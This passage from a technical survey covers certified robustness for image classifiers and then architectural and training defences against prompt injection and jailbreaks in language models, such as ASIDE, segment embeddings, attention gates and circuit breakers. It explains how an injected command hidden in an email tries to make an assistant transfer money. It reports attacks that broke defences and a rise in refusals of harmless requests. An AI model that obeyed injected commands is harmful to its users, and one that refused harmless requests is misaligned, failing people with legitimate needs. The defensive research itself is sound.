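*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) solves this with LiResNet, which makes g a single convolution and moves the activation function after the sum. The block x + g(x) is then one linear operation, so the developer can estimate its norm directly. If g multiplied its input by −0.5, the usual estimate for the block would be 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, but its actual norm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

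This makes depth useful. Hu, Zou and colleagues trained three kinds of network with GloRo on CIFAR-10 and measured certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Blocks | Plain convolutional network (%) | Ordinary ResNet (%) | LiResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| 18 | Training failed | 60.1 | 66.6 |

Batch normalisation is poorly suited to such networks because it can greatly magnify small changes. A LipNeXt block has no normalisation layer. Its orthogonal matrices preserve the size of the signal, which is part of what normalisation does in an ordinary network. LipsFormer, a transformer designed for stable training, replaces layer normalisation with a version that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

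### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

BCOP, an early 2019 network with orthogonal convolutions, reached 75.1% clean accuracy and 58.3% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255. The table shows later results from networks trained without synthetic images. The LiResNet listed there is an enlarged version from 2024.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | Certified, 36/255 (%) | Certified, 72/255 (%) | Certified, 108/255 (%) |
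|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| LOT (2022) | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

Certified accuracy at the smallest radius rose by 15 points from BCOP to the larger LipNeXt. Progress at the largest radius has been less steady. AOL still has the best result there, although its clean accuracy is 10 to 13 points lower than that of the LipNeXt models.

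The larger LipNeXt also has lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at the two larger radii. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute such losses to robust overfitting, which also occurs in adversarial training. With synthetic images added to the training data, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% certified accuracy at the three radii. BRONet with synthetic images reached 87.2% clean accuracy and 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% certified accuracy.

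Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the training set improved certified accuracy by about 5%. This rate may not continue with more data, and even if it does, further gains would soon require enormous datasets.

### ImageNet and larger radii

LiResNet was the first network with certificates of this kind on ImageNet, according to its designers. They had to change the loss as well as the architecture, because GloRo's loss acts only on the closest rival class, which keeps changing when there are many classes. Early in training on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the closest rival differed from one epoch to the next for over 30% of images. Their loss, EMMA, requires a margin over every rival at once. It raised certified accuracy by 1.5 points on Tiny ImageNet but by only 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

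LipNeXt has since scaled the approach to 1 billion and 2 billion parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained separate models, with different settings, for radii of 36/255 and 1, so the two halves of each LipNeXt row below describe different networks.

| Network | Clean, trained for 36/255 (%) | Certified, 36/255 (%) | Clean, trained for 1 (%) | Certified, radius 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
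| BRONet | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet with synthetic images | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion parameters | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The 57.0% clean accuracy and the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 come from different networks. The network with the higher certified accuracy is 16 points lower in clean accuracy than the other. Even the more accurate network is about 22 points below the adversarially trained Swin-L that leads RobustBench, although Swin-L has no certificates.

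At radius 36/255, the larger LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses synthetic images. With synthetic images, BRONet, which has 86 million parameters, is only half a point behind. LipNeXt's gain at radius 1 is more impressive, but it is measured against LiResNet, a much smaller network.

Larger networks do seem to reach higher certified accuracy. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by increasing the width of a 32-block network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels. At a width of 2,048, increasing the depth from 8 to 64 blocks raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 blocks brought no further gain. The largest LipNeXt is still much smaller than the network that Bubeck and Sellke speculated would be needed to fit ImageNet smoothly.

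These networks also train quickly for their size. The version with 1 billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

Randomised smoothing, the main alternative at this scale, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It works with any classifier. Hu, Zou and colleagues acknowledged that it had higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than LiResNet. However, its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Keeping that chance to 0.1% takes about 100,000 extra predictions per image, so researchers usually test the method on only 500 of the 50,000 validation images. LiResNet can certify all 50,000 in under a minute.

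*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents Lipschitz-bounded networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Computing certificates for images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels takes less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing with comparable guarantees. This difference in speed matters most where a system has to respond immediately.

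### Tuning the margin

A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant of 1 needs no λ for its norms, but the developer still has to decide how strongly training should favour large margins. A common loss subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score, then divides all the scores by a temperature t before computing the cross-entropy. With the offset, an example counts as misclassified unless the correct class's original score exceeds every other score by more than m. The offset is typically √2 times the target radius, which is 0.20 for a radius of 36/255 and 1.41 for a radius of 1.

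The temperature determines when training stops widening a margin. With two classes, a margin of 0.5 and an offset of zero, the network assigns the correct class a probability of 62% at t = 1, and widening the margin would still reduce the loss. At t = 0.1, the probability is 99.3%, so widening the margin would barely reduce the loss. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert introduced this temperature along with AOL, which may partly explain why AOL does so well at 108/255 and so poorly on clean images. Comparisons between architectures can therefore mislead if their losses differ, as can comparisons between defences if weight decay differs.

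Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every image a large margin. They prove that limiting the constant limits how well a network can fit arbitrary labels, which in turn sets a minimum for the average margin loss. Their logit annealing loss therefore stops spending effort on images that already have a good margin. If p is the probability of the correct class after the offset and temperature, the loss is

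−t(1 − p)^β ln p

With β = 2, the extra factor reduces the loss to a quarter at p = 0.5 and to a hundredth at p = 0.9. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy, 0.275 with an added reward for large margins and 0.284 with logit annealing.

The benefit of logit annealing depends on the dataset and the radius. For BRONet on ImageNet, it added 1.2 points of certified accuracy at 36/255 and 2.1 at 108/255. For the larger BRONet on CIFAR-10, it added 0.4 points at 36/255 but subtracted 0.5 at 108/255. Logit annealing requires the developer to choose β as well as the offset and the temperature. LipNeXt uses EMMA, which adjusts the required margin for each image but still needs a maximum training radius. LipNeXt sets this to 1.5 times the radius used in testing.

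### When a certificate is wrong

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's iterative calculation could produce non-orthogonal matrices even with 64-bit numbers, and that a standard random initialisation was enough to cause this. SOC's shortened series can also leave a layer with a norm above 1. If the developer still assumes a norm of 1, the certificates are invalid.

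Even a correct formula can give false certificates if the norms used in it are too low. The usual way to estimate a spectral norm is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until it lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. If the developer stops early, the estimate is too low. If ten layers each have a norm of 2 but are estimated at 1.95, the product is 795 instead of 1,024, and every certified radius is 29% too large. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, as a safe replacement.

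Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws beyond rounding errors in GloRo's reference implementation while writing their own certifier and proving its code correct with Dafny, a programming language for verified software. In one demonstration, a model appeared to be certified robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples that the certificates should have ruled out.

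LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits, and shortens the exponential series in its updates. For the smallest updates, the shortened series stretches a vector by less than one part in a million per step. The optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch to stop such errors from building up. Skipping this replacement lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.9 points at a radius of 36/255. Brau and colleagues warn that with reduced precision, whether the Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as in the final calculation.

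### Unsettled questions

Brau and colleagues do not rank the ways of building these layers, because the best choice depends on memory, computation, architecture and target radius. They also question whether ReLU is unsuitable. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and in 2025 Murari and colleagues proved the same for ReLU networks with residual connections. Both results cover networks with a single output, so neither establishes this for classifiers with many classes. In Hu, Hu and Fredrikson's tests, replacing MinMax with a function that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels added only half a point at 36/255.

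It is also unclear whether LipNeXt's kind of optimiser could work with ordinary convolutions. Brau and colleagues know of no update rule that acts directly on a convolution's filter and keeps its norm at 1, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead.

Attention is harder to bound. Its weights depend on the input, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows, and it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have replaced the usual attention scores with distance-based ones, but the resulting bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried transformers with Lipschitz-bounded attention and found them less robust than LiResNets, probably because the bounds were loose. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

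## Architecture changes and training penalties in language models

A certificate for an image classifier covers every change up to a stated size. Researchers have not agreed on such a size for text. An attacker can write whole sentences, and even a short sentence may change what a language model does. Researchers have still tried to make language models robust by changing the architecture to mark which text is data and by adding training penalties on the model's internal representations.

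### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers called its embedding. A token gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer's instructions, the user's request or a web page. The attention layers then process all the embeddings together. Wu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) that the model receives the tokens' meaning and order but no information about their authority.

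This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in text that the model should only process. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find the details of a talk, and one of the emails contains an order to transfer money. The model has to infer from context that the order is part of the data.

Developers usually mark the boundaries with special tokens. Because only a few tokens carry the information, Wu and colleagues expect its influence to fade in long documents. An attacker who learns the markers may also be able to misuse them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

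*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that no model can prevent every injection if it uses shared embeddings for instructions and data and nothing enforces a separation between them. Part of the argument is that developers can train on only a finite number of examples, while an attacker can phrase the same command in endless ways. Even if the proof is correct, it rules out only perfect prevention, so successful attacks could still become rare.

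### Robustness without a perturbation budget

A budget of 8/255 makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the original picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that this reasoning fails for language models because a model should never produce certain harmful content, whatever the input, so the attacker has no original to stay close to. They report that researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. In the email example, the attacker writes the entire email.

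Text also makes the attacker's search harder. An attacker can adjust a pixel's value slightly along the gradient, but can only swap one token for another. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) notes that a larger image budget requires no extra computation and can only help the attacker, whereas a longer string also enlarges the search. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens and 10¹⁸⁰ strings of 40, so an automated attack may fail only because it searched too little.

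Two recent proposals measure the attacker's effort instead of the size of the perturbation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts the arithmetic operations an attack uses. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on, say, 90% of harmful requests. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker would need 230. Both measures depend on the attack, so a better attack lowers them even if the model stays the same. A perturbation budget doesn't have this problem because it is part of the threat model.

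Most papers simply report the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that work on a particular benchmark.

### Segment embeddings

Wu and colleagues add a vector to each token's embedding to show where the token came from. The model learns four of these vectors, one each for system instructions, user instructions, data and its own output. If the vector for data is (0.5, −0.5), a token with the embedding (3, 1) enters the model as (3.5, 0.5) when it appears in data. Llama 3 8B's embeddings have 4,096 numbers, so the four vectors add 16,384 parameters to about 8 billion.

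Llama 2 13B was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, and again on data that included injected commands for the model to ignore. The test commands told the model to print a certain word. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did not print the word, averaged over four types of attack. The modified attacks differed from those in the training data.

| Training data | Attacks | Special markers (%) | Segment embeddings (%) |
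|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 50.60 | 66.35 |
| Ordinary | Modified | 50.72 | 61.06 |
| With injected commands | Standard | 99.16 | 99.76 |
| With injected commands | Modified | 82.93 | 90.26 |

The segment embeddings improved results by up to 16 points, but including injected commands in the training data improved the version with markers by 32 to 49 points. Ordinary performance hardly changed. On AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges the answers, the versions with markers and with segment embeddings scored within 1.5 points of each other. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers limited robustness against adaptive attacks, and they tested only models with 8 or 13 billion parameters in single-turn conversations.

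### Rotating the embeddings of data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give each token two embeddings without adding any parameters. A token in an instruction keeps its usual embedding. If the same token appears in data, the model divides the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

Rotating the embedding of a piece of data by 90 degrees changes its direction but not its length, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The surrounding software decides which text counts as data, so an attacker who writes an email cannot prevent the rotation. The developer adds the rotation to an existing model and then fine-tunes the model so that it learns what the rotation means.

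To test this, Zverev and colleagues used a score defined in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024). They put a simple extra command, such as a question with a known answer, in either the instructions or the data. If a model follows 600 of 1,000 such commands in the instructions, its utility is 60%. If it ignores 480 of those 600 when they appear in the data, its separation score is 80%.

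The researchers trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 ordinary examples that contained no attacks. The standard versions had special markers and a prompt explaining which part of the input was data. The table shows four of the six models.

| Model | Separation, standard (%) | Separation, segment embeddings (%) | Separation, ASIDE (%) | Utility, standard (%) | Utility, ASIDE (%) |
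|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

The other two models also separated instructions from data better with ASIDE, but their utility fell, from 70.3% to 63.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% for Mistral 7B. Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to a brittle utility measure, since the model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly. Across the six models, AlpacaEval scores changed by less than 3 points.

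ASIDE also lowered the average success rate of prompt injection across the six models, from 14.7% to 4.9% on a set of text tasks and from 15.3% to 8.8% on a set of coding tasks. On the benchmark that Wu and colleagues had used, the average fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the effect varied greatly between models. The rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen 3 8B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. Chance may explain part of the Qwen 3 gain, because the standard model's result had a standard deviation of 29 points over three runs. When users attacked the model directly, ASIDE lowered attack success by about 9 points on two benchmarks, by 2.7 on a third and not at all on a fourth.

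With the same Llama 2 13B and the standard attacks, segment embeddings lowered attack success by only about 1 point here, compared with the 16-point gain that Wu and colleagues reported in the original study. The two groups used different versions of the training data and chose their training settings differently, and nobody has established which difference mattered.

The rotation may work better than an added vector because later layers preserve it. Zverev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell instructions from data using each layer's activations. At the input, classification was perfect with both segment embeddings and ASIDE. In later layers, accuracy with segment embeddings fell to about the standard model's level, while accuracy with ASIDE stayed higher. The embeddings also directly affected behaviour. The ASIDE model obeyed nearly twice as many injected commands when the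 researchers gave those commands the embeddings for instructions instead of data.

For Qwen 3 8B, 90 degrees gave the best separation of eight angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees, and the score fell steadily on either side.

### ASIDE on a model that uses tools

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ASIDE on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The test was only partly independent, because three of the researchers had worked on ASIDE and the paper proposes a competing method.

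The rotation still separated instructions from data. Injected commands in the separation benchmark succeeded 8.7% of the time, down from 71.3%, while utility fell only from 93.0% to 89.6%. But the model could barely use tools any more. On AgentDojo, a set of office tasks that require calling software functions, it solved 9.5% of 95 tasks without any attack, compared with 63.2% for the original model. It often wrote that it was fetching something but then made no call. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the model rarely acted at all.

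Shilov and colleagues tried eight combinations of training data, training method and choice of which text to rotate. Utility on the separation benchmark ranged from 9.6% to 91.5%, but no version solved more than 10.5% of the AgentDojo tasks. When they trained only small added matrices and left the original weights unchanged, the model solved 8.4% of the tasks with the rotation and 64.2% in a control run without it, so the fine-tuning data alone did not cause the low scores.

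ASIDE also did worse when a prompt contained worked examples. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy barely changed without examples but fell from 68.3% to 52.1% with five. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the model learned patterns specific to the short, single-turn training prompts.

### Gates on attention

Their own method changes attention but leaves the embeddings and all the model's original weights unchanged. A transformer layer contains many attention heads, each of which assigns an attention weight to every earlier token. The method multiplies these attention weights by learned factors between 0 and 1, which depend on whether a token is trusted, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injected command. With factors of 1 and 0.1, the request gets 0.5/0.55, or 91%, of the attention,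 and the command gets 9%.

Each head learns its own factors, so some heads can still process the document normally. GPT-OSS-20B needs only 18,432 trainable parameters, and its five-shot accuracy on MMLU-Pro changed by no more than about a point. In Llama 3.3 70B, the gates reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 23.1% to 0.9%, while the share of tasks solved when there was no attack rose from 53.7% to 58.5%. On AgentDyn, a similar benchmark, the share solved fell from 33.7% to 18.3%.

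As a side effect, the gates reduced the share of injected commands that GPT-OSS-20B flagged from 11.0% to 3.1% in a test that asked it to flag suspicious emails. The training data contained injected commands, so the improvement in robustness doesn't come from the architecture alone.

*Semantic Overlays* (2026) aims to separate instructions from data with less disruption, using annotations that leave the model's weights frozen and that a developer can switch on for individual requests. Because methods start from different baseline scores, the paper compares them by how much of the gap to a perfect separation score each one closes. On Qwen 3 8B, ASIDE raises the score from 45.3 to 71.4 out of 100, closing 48% of the gap. The paper reports 96% for its own method, but on a different model.

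### Circuit breakers

Some training penalties act on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that a layer computes for each token. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) penalise representations associated with harmful output. They reason that many different prompts may lead to the same harmful answer, so a penalty tied to the answer requires neither a list of attacks nor a perturbation budget.

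They start with a copy of the model and train it against the frozen original, using two sets of text. One contains harmful answers. For these, the rerouting loss is

L_s = max(0, cos(r, r′))

where r is the original model's representation, r′ is the new model's, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. If r = (3, 4) and r′ = (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96. If r′ = (−4, 3), the two are at right angles and the loss is zero. The new model therefore learns to replace the original representation with an unrelated one, and its harmful answers typically break off into meaningless text.

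The other set contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse harmful requests, examples of correct refusals. Here the retain loss keeps the representations close to the original:

L_r = ‖r − r′‖

The total loss is c_s L_s + c_r L_r, and the weights change during training. At step t of T, they are

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

At the start, the rerouting loss has weight α and the retain loss has weight 0. Halfway through, the weights are 0.75α and 0.25α, and at the end both are 0.5α. The low initial weight on the retain loss does little harm because the new model starts out identical to the original. Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. They applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained only small added matrices.

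The table gives the average success rate over nine attacks and a test with no attack. MT-Bench rates the quality of ordinary answers out of 10.

| Model | Training | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original | 76.7 | 7.60 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Adversarial training | 31.7 | 6.00 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Circuit breakers | 9.8 | 7.53 | 3.4 |
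| Llama 3 8B | Original | 38.1 | 8.05 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | 3.8 | 8.00 | 6.2 |

Circuit breakers did much better than adversarial training on average, though the adversarially trained model was more robust to the attack used in its training. Even with circuit breakers, the most successful attack on the Mistral model worked 23.3% of the time, a higher rate than the average suggests. Adding circuit breakers to Llama 3 nearly tripled its refusals of harmless requests.

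Zou and colleagues also tested circuit breakers on a model that accepts images. They used PGD with a pixel budget of 32/255 to find images that made the model comply with harmful requests. Circuit breakers reduced the compliance rate from 91.0% to 14.3%. Zou and colleagues stress that the method would not protect an image classifier, because a wrong label such as "dog" is not harmful and so has no harmful representation to penalise.

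Retesting exposed weaknesses in circuit breakers, as it did in several image defences. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate for attacks on the models' input embeddings, although the original paper had claimed high robustness to them. These attacks feed chosen numbers directly into the model instead of text, and Zou and colleagues had called this threat model unrealistically strong.

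### Use in deployed models

No developer appears to have documented using ASIDE, segment embeddings or circuit breakers in a widely used model. Gray Swan AI, a company where several of the circuit-breaker researchers worked, built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other controls on representations. This shows that circuit breakers can be part of a complete model, but not that they are widely used.

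OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to give some sources of instructions priority over others, and Meta-SecAlign-70B is a released version of Llama trained to ignore injected commands. Neither kind of training changes the model's architecture or penalises its internal representations.

Customers often cannot change a model's architecture or training themselves. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that retraining a model to separate instructions from data is difficult without access to its weights. The companies that own closed models could do it, and may have done so without publishing the details.

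### Comparison with image classifiers

Tuning is at least as difficult as for image networks. Zou and colleagues used α = 5 for Mistral and α = 10 for Llama 3. They also tried pushing harmful representations towards a fixed random direction, as earlier work had done. On Mistral, this reduced attack success to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss over the same attacks, but lowered MT-Bench from 7.5 to 7.1. On Llama 3, the training did not converge. The choice of examples also mattered. Leaving refusals out of the retain set for Llama 3 lowered attack success from 2.5% to 0.6% but made the model less capable.

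The effects of a change are also hard to predict from a quick test. ASIDE's separation and utility scores on GPT-OSS-20B did not predict that the model would stop using tools. Researchers were able to study such effects in small image networks by testing thousands of designs. A similar study of changes like ASIDE might be feasible. Fine-tuning one of the original ASIDE models took at most three hours on eight GPUs, so 6,466 variants would need up to about 155,000 GPU hours, compared with 107,000 for the adversarially trained image networks. Changes that require training a language model from scratch would need far more compute.

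Worst-case robustness is much harder to measure. On one benchmark, a fixed set of injected commands never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, but Shilov and colleagues trained attackers that succeeded up to 97% of the time. With the attention gates, the trained attackers succeeded at most 10% of the time. An attacker with full access to the model could still reach 50%, but needed about three times as much computation as without the gates.

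Certifying a language model's accuracy, as is done for Lipschitz-bounded image networks, would require precise definitions of the inputs an attacker may use and the outputs that count as failures. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences without these definitions. Failure counts are also uncertain, because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that filters outputs in a similar way to the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss the harmful answers that the judge misses.
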